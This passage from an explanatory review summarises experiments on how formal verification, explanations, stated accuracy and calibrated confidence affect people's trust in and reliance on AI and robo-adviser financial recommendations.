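The differences in trust and money invested between the three AI versions could easily be due to chance. Verification did make people feel they understood the adviser better. The median investment was €15,000 higher with verification than without any assurance, but a test suited to such uneven data found no clear difference (*p* = 0.417). The study can't rule out an increase of up to about €12,000 in the average investment. The money was imaginary and the explanation of formal verification was short, so people with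 real savings at stake and a better explanation might respond differently.

Tausch and colleagues also report that people invested significantly more with the human than with the three AI versions combined. However, the statistics they give fit a comparison with the unchecked AI alone, where the gap was about €8,000. The gap was about €5,600 against all three AI versions, which is weaker evidence of a preference for humans.

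Explaining the advice also had no clear effect on whether real customers accepted it. *Algorithmic Transparency and Portfolio Choices* (Boulu-Reshef, Direr and Louafi, 2026) reports an experiment at a French robo-adviser covering 4,645 savings contracts. Some clients saw a chart of the factors behind their recommended risk level, such as investment horizon and financial capacity. They accepted the recommendation 55.26% of the time, compared with 54.63% for clients who did not see the chart (*p* = 0.666). With this many contracts, an effect of more than about four percentage points in either direction is unlikely.

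The chart described the typical client at each risk level, not the client's own answers, so it gave people little help in spotting a mistake about themselves. The study also included only people who signed a contract, so it would have missed anyone the chart deterred from signing. An explanation could make clients more selective without changing overall acceptance, but the researchers couldn't test this because they had no measure of which recommendations were right.

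### Stating accuracy and showing confidence

Performance information seems to have more influence. *Human-Robo-advisor collaboration in decision-making* (Mahmud, Islam and Krishnan, 2025) reports an experiment with 334 people in which information about a robo-adviser's performance affected how much they relied on it. Whether the advice mentioned gains or losses also affected their reliance, so they were not responding only to evidence of quality.

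An accuracy figure needs a comparison to be meaningful. The savings bank's advice was right on seven of ten loans, but investing in every loan would have been right just as often. If its checks supported it, a bank could tell customers, "Of 100 recent recommendations, 70 were right before our advisers' review and 72 were right after it. Investing in every loan would have been right 70 times." They would then know that review helped only slightly. They might also notice the uncertainty in the recommendations. Kapadia and colleagues warn that financial advice can seem clear and credible without acknowledging any uncertainty.

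People may not make full use of an AI's stated accuracy. Participants in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* read that the AI had been right about 76% of the time, yet they were right only about half the time after seeing its answers. They would probably have been right much more often if they had followed every answer.

A customer also can't use an AI's overall accuracy to decide which recommendations to doubt, but might be able to use its confidence in each one. Suppose an AI is confident in half of its recommendations and is right on 85% of those and 55% of the rest, or 70% overall. A customer who is right 65% of the time on both kinds of case could follow the confident recommendations, decide the others alone and be right 75% of the time. This works only if the AI's stated confidence matches its actual accuracy. A bank can check this by grouping past recommendations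 by confidence and counting how many in each group were right.

Even accurate confidence ratings may have little effect. *Does Calibration Affect Human Actions?* (2025) describes an earlier study in which a model's stated and observed accuracy substantially changed people's trust, but the confidence attached to each prediction barely did. When people and AI answered questions together in *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026), the AI's confidence did not strongly predict whether people switched to its answer, though the quality of its explanation made a difference. In *Humans incorrectly reject confident accusatory AI judgments* (2025), participants who had information about an AI's accuracy and confidence detected deception with 76% accuracy, compared with 90% for the AI alone.

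A bank could use the AI's confidence to withhold uncertain recommendations or, as some lenders already do, send them to staff. Customers would receive fewer bad recommendations without having to interpret a percentage. The bank would still need to check how customers treated the remaining recommendations, because Wolczynski and colleagues found that when an AI gives no advice on some decisions, this can change how readily people accept its advice on others.
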